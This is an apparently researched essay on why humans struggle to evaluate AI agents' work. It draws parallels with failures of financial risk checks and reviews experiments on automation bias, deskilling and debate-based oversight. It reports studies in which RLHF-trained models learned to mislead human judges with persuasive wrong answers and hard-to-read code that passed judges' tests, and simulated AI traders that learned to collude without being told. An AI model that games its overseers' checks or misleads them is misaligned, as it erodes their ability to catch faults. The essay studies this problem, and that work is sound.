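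Top-rated mortgage securities failed on a much larger scale. Banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold the right to the repayments in layers. The safest layers would take losses last, and credit rating agencies gave them the highest grade, triple-A. Buyers saw the grade and a history of few defaults, most of it from years when house prices were rising. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

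Banks hired a company called Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans they were buying. Over 18 months in 2006 and 2007, it found that 28% of the loans it checked failed to meet the required standards, but the banks accepted 39% of those failed loans anyway. This process-based evaluation had found the problem, but investors who relied on the securities' ratings generally did not learn the results.

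The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on some of these securities. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit responsible, told investors it was hard to imagine a realistic scenario of AIG "losing one dollar in any of those transactions". But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash if the market value of the securities fell, long before anyone knew the final losses. Goldman Sachs had asked for $1.8 billion about two weeks before Cassano spoke. Several of AIG's top executives told the commission they had not known about these terms until the demands began. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued AIG with an $85 billion loan.

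The short-volatility funds of February 2018 differ from the other two cases because the danger was public. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the American stock market to swing, derived from option prices. Credit Suisse's product XIV gained when contracts on the future level of the VIX fell, and the bank had warned in the prospectus that XIV's long-term expected value was zero. XIV nearly tripled in value in 2017, a very calm year. On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, the VIX jumped from 17 to 37, and XIV lost more than 90% of its value. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later explained that products like XIV had made the jump worse because they all had to buy VIX contracts as prices rose.

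### How well the remedies work

XIV's investors could have read the warning, but years of gains would have been more persuasive. Disclosure can also fail because the information is hard to interpret. Lo's second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, never sells an option. It trades 500 ordinary stocks and buys more of each one when its price falls. When one stock drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold put options, but they look like bargain hunting unless the shares, cash and borrowing are carefully analyzed together. An investor could have a full list of the fund's positions and still not understand its risk, much as a reviewer could have an AI agent's full log and not understand its code.

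*Stress tests* are more direct, because they estimate what a fund would lose in an event that its record does not contain. A simple one would have shown the risk in Lo's first fund on its opening day. The fund had $10 million and received about $1.1 million for its first options, which required it to pay $230,000 for every point by which the S&P 500 finished below 360. The index stood at 387. Four years earlier, in October 1987, it had fallen by 20% in a single day. A repeat would have taken the index to about 308 and cost the fund $12 million, which was more than the fund had.

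The result of a stress test depends on the scenario and on who runs the test. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied the official stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies that the government took over in September 2008. They found that the regulator had never updated the test's statistical model and that the test's scenario for house prices was too mild. At a US arm of Allianz, the managers of several funds that sold options falsified stress test results. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in one report to investors they changed a projected loss of about 42% to about 4% by deleting a digit. The funds lost billions of dollars in March 2020.

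Deferred pay gives hidden risks more time to surface, but Foster and Young calculate that it would not deter many imitators. Suppose an imitator aims to beat the safe rate by 10% a year and receives a bonus only after ten years. The chance of earning the bonus is 39%, but an imitator who earns it will have grown the fund from $100 million to about $350 million. The expected bonus is therefore $43 million, or about $26 million after discounting. Requiring managers to invest their own money is little better as a deterrent, because fair bets leave the average value of that money unchanged.

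Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had stronger financial incentives to serve shareholders did no better in the 2008 crisis than other banks, and possibly did worse. One explanation is that these executives had not recognised the risks, in which case no pay scheme could have led them to avoid those risks.

In *model validation*, people who did not build a model check its design and results. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that halved the estimated risk of one of the bank's trading units. The bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as its author had intended, which made prices seem less volatile. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year.

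Still, risk models probably do some good. Hedge funds that used formal ones performed significantly better in the worst months of 2008, and those that used stress tests predicted more accurately how they would do in a falling market. Some of this may be because better-run funds are more likely to use models.

### Rules for banks that use AI

American regulators had issued guidance on validating models in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan's reviewers approved its faulty model. They replaced it in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under this guidance, validation includes checking whether a model is conceptually sound and comparing its outputs with what happened, so banks that follow it combine process-based and outcome-based evaluation.

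But the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that even the most mature discipline of risk management had therefore excluded the systems that most need it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the new, narrower definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and systems that follow fixed rules. The guidance has little force even where it applies, since regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it.

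Regulators began to fill this gap within months. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, had published questions and risk categories for bank inspections. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter.

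On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the announcement deals with ordinary uses of it in lending, payments, fraud detection and trading. The framework, OCC (2026), suggests that examiners judge an AI system by the harm it could do and how much it can do without a person, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible correction to the April guidance, whose definition of a model would leave out many such simple programs.

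According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, but the framework sets no requirements for banks. It distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the system and can step in. The second arrangement is cheaper, but it works only if the person can recognise a bad action in time. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The framework is only a month old, so nobody yet knows whether it will change how banks check their systems.

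Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which AI trading programs learned by trial and error from the money they made. The programs learned to avoid competing hard with one another and earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. A bank that judged such a program by its profits alone would have considered it a success. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents and the markets were artificial, so the study shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

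### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial losses eventually show up in prices. Long-Term Capital Management's trades looked good for four years, but by September 1998 everyone could see that they had failed and roughly how much they had lost. Security holes and poor design in AI-written software may never come to light in this way. Finance is easier to evaluate in this respect, yet evaluators there still failed repeatedly.

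People in finance also usually know what they are hiding. The Allianz managers knew they had altered the reports, so prosecutors could charge them and colleagues could testify. Foster and Young note that investors lose their money whether a manager is a fraud or sincerely mistaken. But the remedy depends heavily on which it is, because fines, deposits and threats of prison can deter only someone who knows about a risk. They do little about a fault that an AI agent has because its training rewarded work that passed the checks, when neither the developer nor the user knows about the fault.

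In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic about AI. Foster and Young's imitator makes only fair bets, so a hidden chance of ruin must offset every gain in its record. An AI agent that writes better code than its predecessor may just be better, and its good results need not carry a hidden risk. Beating the market for ten years is also more suspicious than fixing a thousand software bugs, because investors compete for the same profits, while one company's working software does not prevent another's from working.

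Companies can also test an agent in ways that investors cannot test a fund manager, since nobody can rerun the markets of 1998 to see whether a fund would survive them again. A company can give an agent the same job a hundred times, include conditions that have never occurred in practice, and inspect every result before any customer depends on it.

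## Experiments on people judging AI work without help

The people who accept an agent's work are harder to test than the agent, which a company can run on the same job a hundred times. Experimenters choose work whose faults they already know and count how many flawed pieces a judge accepts. They also have to count how much sound work the judge rejects, because someone who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless as a judge.

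### Following the prompt and ignoring the gauges

Long before language models existed, psychologists ran such experiments with flight simulators to study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to each of 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

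The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed them 65% of the time, even though the same screen showed everything they needed to catch the error.

These students estimated that about 82% of the aid's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its accuracy and still failed to check it. The aid improved their overall score from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. Anyone who judged the aid by that score would have been right to adopt it, but would not have learned how poorly the students caught its mistakes.

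Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) note in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that professional pilots in flight simulators had also made both kinds of error, missing problems that the automation failed to announce and following it when it was wrong.

Mosier and colleagues tested whether holding people accountable makes them check automation more carefully, using students and commercial pilots on simulated flights. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But assigning accountability to pilots as part of the experiment made no significant difference to their performance. Conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. A company that makes a manager sign for every AI-written change therefore can't assume that the manager will read it more carefully.

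### Training a model on people's approval

Developers often train language models on human approval, whereas the flight aid did not learn from the students' reactions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge the outputs of small language models from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

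In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programming. They had noticed that judges relied on two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

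| Task | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, reward model built on general preferences | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so almost none of the extra approval reflected better work. On the reading task, the judges accepted well over half of the wrong answers, more than they would have by tossing a coin. They also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence than before. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

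The programming results show how judging programs by their test results failed. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read and pushed judges towards relying on tests.

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found serious faults in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer from what remained, and the reward model never saw the passages. A model that cannot find the right answer, and is not rewarded for finding it, can improve its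 score only by arguing more persuasively. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading setups, but used full passages and a newer model (Llama 3.1), and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy fell to near chance, but unlike in the original experiment, the reward score did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result was therefore fragile, and the choice of model or prompt may explain part of it.

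They did not repeat the experiment with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. Their criticism mostly concerns how the wrong answers became persuasive, and it does not change the fact that people accepted about two-thirds of them. The time limit also matters, because judges in the reading task could only skim the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read.

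### What happened when judges had more time

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave their judges more time. They were studying *scalable oversight*, or methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are at the task. The researchers chose questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know the answers.

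In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions and then discussed them with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each person, the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four questions. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers.

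Each of the 192 people faced one wrong answer from the model. They avoided accepting it in 72 cases, so the false acceptance rate was about 62%. Even this result overstates their ability to judge the answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. People caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or did both in only 40 cases.

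They also rejected good answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, so they corrected the model on 72 questions but went wrong on about 100 that it had answered correctly. If the same people judged a model that was right 95% of the time, and their error rates stayed the same, they would finish with about 80% accuracy (0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.375), far below the 95% they would get by accepting every answer. As models improve, accepting every answer therefore produces better average results than mediocre checking, although it lets every error through.

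Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though they did better when the model was wrong.

### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

The conversations had a weakness, since people could consult only the system they were judging. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. The freelancers gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's written answer, after seeing it, and after their research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

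The control group was right 74% of the time. The other group also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 and was right 73% of the time, not a significant difference. People spent about 16 hours each on research and were about as accurate as they would have been if they had believed the model.

On average, people's research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although later recruits could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But a judge's growing confidence was often a misleading sign that the checking had worked.

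Recchia and colleagues suggest *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes and giving it too much weight. For example, a wrong answer about contract law may state a real rule correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule finds that it exists, feels reassured, and may never check whether it fits the case.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. Some questions might lead anyone who searches the web to the wrong answer, even if they hadn't seen an AI system's answer first. An extra group of ten people did the research without any AI answer and averaged 73%, almost the same as the others. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI answer first holds good researchers back.

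### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors reported the more hopeful result that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Many participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that ordinary people could find its mistakes by asking the right questions.

They might have managed this without finding any mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair is right 82% of the time (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70). The pair beats the model only because the person can answer some questions the model gets wrong. Once the model can answer every question the person can, this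 method is no better than copying the model on every question.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this on the factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was wider, at 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examination had led people to the correct answers, one might expect longer conversations to have helped.

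This evidence is suggestive at best. People probably ask more about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway, so long conversations could be useful and still be more common when answers are wrong. The reading questions in the same data also didn't show this pattern, since conversations were equally long for correct and incorrect answers. Still, Recchia's own participants knew little about the subjects, and they failed to beat the model.

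### When the honest answer is "I don't know"

Judges in most of these experiments had to pick a side or had a reason to, whereas a reviewer at work can admit to not understanding something and ask for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer "I don't know". The AI advice was usually wrong, yet access to it nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, and people became more confident but less accurate. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones.

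Money partly restored their caution, which suggests that they could still recognise their own ignorance when it mattered. This is compatible with the results from Recchia's later recruits because the tasks differed. A bonus can encourage people to admit that they do not understand a legal argument, but finding the error in it takes more law than they could learn in 20 minutes.

The experiments also used an adviser that was usually wrong, while today's systems are right far more often on questions of this kind. The results show that a fluent answer can remove people's doubts, but a better adviser would reduce their accuracy much less, and might improve it.

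### Would experts do better?

The most useful comparison for the refund program would give experienced reviewers and beginners the same AI-written code containing *seeded defects*, faults planted on purpose to measure how often reviewers catch them. The experiments above do only part of this. Wen and colleagues used people with relevant experience but did not compare stronger judges with weaker ones. In Recchia's second study, professional experience in medicine or law made no significant difference, but only 16 participants had medical experience and 10 had legal experience. The analysis also combined their performance on all the questions, which could easily have hidden a lawyer's advantage on the law questions.

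Expertise also tends to be narrower than a job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied too heavily on AI, particularly on work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Agents make such work much easier to take on, so a company may be assigning its experts to review code they could not have written.

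Researchers have begun to plant errors in AI-written advice on analysis as well as in factual answers. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reviewed eight AI suggestions for their research proposals, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion drew an invalid conclusion from the results of an analysis. The researchers asked 65 students to justify each decision in writing and another 65 only to accept or reject each suggestion. A configuration error stopped students in the second group from choosing several suggestions individually, so the researchers did not analyse which ones that group accepted. As a result, the experiment can't show whether having to justify decisions makes students accept fewer flawed suggestions.

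Even a well-run experiment of this kind can understate or overstate how well reviewers judge AI work on the job. Paid strangers have little reason to care what happens after they submit an answer, while a manager will hear from customers who did not get their refunds. A manager can also ask a colleague, reject code for being unreadable, or try it on a few accounts first. But participants know that they are there to judge and that some of the work is wrong, while a reviewer whose last 200 changes were fine has less reason to expect a fault in the next one. That change may also run to 5,000 lines, whereas Wen's judges saw a short program.

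These experiments also did not follow the same evaluators as the work became harder. Recchia's freelancers spent weeks on their questions, but GPT-4 did not improve during that time and the questions came in random order. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence about how often people can be wrong at a given level of difficulty, but they cannot show whether people fall further behind over the years, either because agents take on more complex work or because reviewers lose practice.

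## Trials of whether relying on AI weakens the skill to check it

People lose practice at their work as a machine takes it over, and this may also happen to people who review what AI produces. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches for trouble. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In an emergency, the operator has to diagnose the fault and take control of a process that is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day.

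Experienced operators could move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may overshoot like a beginner. The operator would then find it hard to tell whether an odd reading came from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction.

Bainbridge's argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that experts lose skills they stop using. The second is that newcomers fail to acquire those skills, because people remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise and get feedback. The third is that a whole industry may run short of experts, because its automated systems depend on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations won't have. Bainbridge suggested giving operators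 manual control for part of each shift, or practice in a simulator, but didn't measure any of these losses.

### Learning a new tool with an AI assistant

The best experiment on newcomers is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant for help with two coding tasks, including complete and correct code for both. The rest had only the instructions and web search.

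Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where the research was done, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. On either figure, a typical person in the AI group scored lower than about three-quarters of those who worked without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

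The quiz tested skills that a supervisor needs: finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. It did not test writing code. The gap between people with and without AI was largest on the questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code, probably because people without AI got more practice with errors. They ran into a median of three during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one for people with AI.

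Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
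| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People who typed out the assistant's code learned no more than people who pasted it, so the effort to understand the code seems to matter more than typing it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with. To find out whether these habits protect learning, researchers would have to assign them at random.

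The randomised comparison is good evidence that access to an AI assistant can reduce what people learn about a new tool in their first hour, but much weaker evidence about their skill a year later. The participants received a flat $150, were told to work as fast as they could, and did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than a chat assistant because agents require even less participation. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

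Bodkin and colleagues cite a related 2025 study of essay writing by Nataliya Kosmyna and co-authors, which reported that relying on a language model reduced people's recall, mental engagement and sense of ownership. The study is much weaker evidence about the ability to evaluate work. Only 54 people took part, and only 18 returned for the session in which they switched between writing with and without AI. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes, but this activity can fall simply because a task has become easier. People who can't quote an essay that a chatbot largely wrote also haven't necessarily become worse at judging essays.

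### When AI helps people learn

AI can also teach, and its effect depends heavily on whether it does the exercise for the learner. Hamsa Bastani and co-authors ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than those who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. In a randomised trial at Harvard by Gregory Kestin and co-authors, physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

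*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy (inspecting the bowel with a camera) using AI with doctors who had learned it without AI. Those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

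### Experienced doctors working without the AI

Colonoscopy has also provided the best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill. AI software marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, and researchers commonly judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

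Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

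Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same months. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period. Adjusting for sex and for whether a patient was over 60 barely changed the result, but this could not account for unrecorded differences.

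Even when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The software may have only partly made up for their reduced vigilance, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without AI. Data from similar clinics that had not adopted AI could have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the study did not include any.

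Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, especially since they still worked without AI on many days. A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A habit of waiting for the software's prompts could harm patients while it lasts, but it might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

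### Later studies of the same question

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loss of skill persists. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

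| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They still seemed to find more afterwards than before, but this rise almost disappears when differences between individual doctors are taken into account. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly. Their results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

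The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian team, which includes Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, points out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, so any loss may have been mainly in small growths.

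Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase. The same problem affects a three-year study of 53 doctors by Taishi Okumura and co-authors. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others did not change significantly. The study shows that people can improve while using AI part of the time, but it does not show whether they would have improved more without it.

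*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. The Polish team later called that work "hypothesis-generating". The evidence that AI makes experts lose skills is therefore weak and mixed. It is also a poor guide to the effect on programmers, because spotting polyps is a visual search that doctors repeat several times a day, while a programmer may go months without writing code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one AI user said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but such an impression is weaker evidence than a test.

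### Whether checking needs the same skills as doing

Losing a skill matters less if the person no longer needs it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study that doctors may be redirecting their attention. With software looking for polyps, a doctor might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to how people adapted to calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe when doctors can no longer cope with software that is missing, faulty or misleading.

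In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group did worse on the skills a code reviewer would use. The quiz didn't test memory for commands, and a reviewer probably doesn't need to remember every one. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions scored 86%, which suggests that people can learn to understand code without writing it, though two people are far too few to establish this.

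Bainbridge identified a harder problem, which arises when a plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for a task. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. More practice at the old manual task would help the operator notice some bad results and take over, but it would not help them follow decisions that are beyond human judgement.

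van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it turned off. That may need close supervision. In the first pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings.

### Where future experts will come from

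A profession can run short of experts if it trains fewer people or if its trainees learn less. The experiment with Trio gives some reason to worry that trainees will learn less, but it covered only an hour with a new tool, and becoming an expert takes years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used field data on how people practise and found that newer cohorts practised differently, in a way consistent with AI use. Its tests ruled out some other explanations but did not establish that AI was the cause.

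AI may also reduce the pressure to train beginners by letting them do work they could not do alone. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but could no longer do it once the AI was gone. A company that needed only the finished analysis might see no reason to teach them.

A shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, and each year 50 retire and 50 people who have finished eight years of training replace them. If the number of people starting training halves today, there will still be 1,000 experts in eight years. The total then falls by 25 a year, to 700 twenty years from today. Better AI tutoring could shorten the training and slow the decline, but only if people still enter the profession and do enough of the work themselves to learn it.

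## Experiments on giving human judges AI help

A person who cannot judge an agent's work alone may be able to judge it with help from another AI system. If the refund program is too long for the manager to read, a second model can read all 5,000 lines and point out what looks wrong. This is the strongest reply to the worry that people will fall behind, because the helper can improve as fast as the agent does. But the manager still has to judge whether the second model's help is any good.

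### Critiques, debates and smaller tasks

A *critique* is a list of faults that a model reports in a piece of work. Suppose a model reviewing the refund code reports that a customer who bought a $40 jacket with a half-price voucher would get $40 back. The manager can check this claim by placing a test order and returning it, without having to understand the code or search for the fault. If the model reports no faults, the manager learns little without knowing how often it misses them.

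Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed *debate* in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. One model might argue that the refund code is correct, and the other that it overpays customers who used vouchers. The first replies that the program looks up the discounted price. The second points to the line that takes the full price from the catalogue. The dispute is now about one line instead of 5,000, and the manager can ask any programmer to read it. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. It can fail if one side's argument is so complicated that the other cannot show the judge where the mistake is.

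*Task splitting* replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. The manager could ask separately which purchases the program covers, how it works out what a customer paid, and whether it sends that amount, then check each answer against a few real orders. These checks can still miss faults in how the parts fit together. For example, one part may correctly calculate a refund of 20 dollars and pass on the number 20, which the next part is designed to read as cents. Both parts pass their own checks, but the customer gets 20 cents.

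*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a strict protocol in which a person accepts a claim only because it has passed a series of checks. If a false claim has at most a 30% chance of passing each check, its chance of passing five in a row is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. This calculation requires the 30% limit to hold at every check, whatever the earlier answers were, because a model's answers can steer the person towards checks that the false claim will pass.

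### Early results

In 2022, William Saunders and co-authors at OpenAI found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, though the AI critics also reported problems that did not exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that larger models were better critics but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether flaws become easier or harder to find as models improve.

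Samuel Bowman's experiment with chat assistance that same year also looked promising, although people's own knowledge probably explains part of the gain. In 2024, OpenAI tested an AI critic for computer code that outperformed individual people. But people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with weaker AI models as judges. In several earlier experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, so debate could help simply by bringing out the evidence. When Kenton's judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer directly.

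### Debate compared with a single adviser

Two recent experiments used human judges to compare debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

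| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
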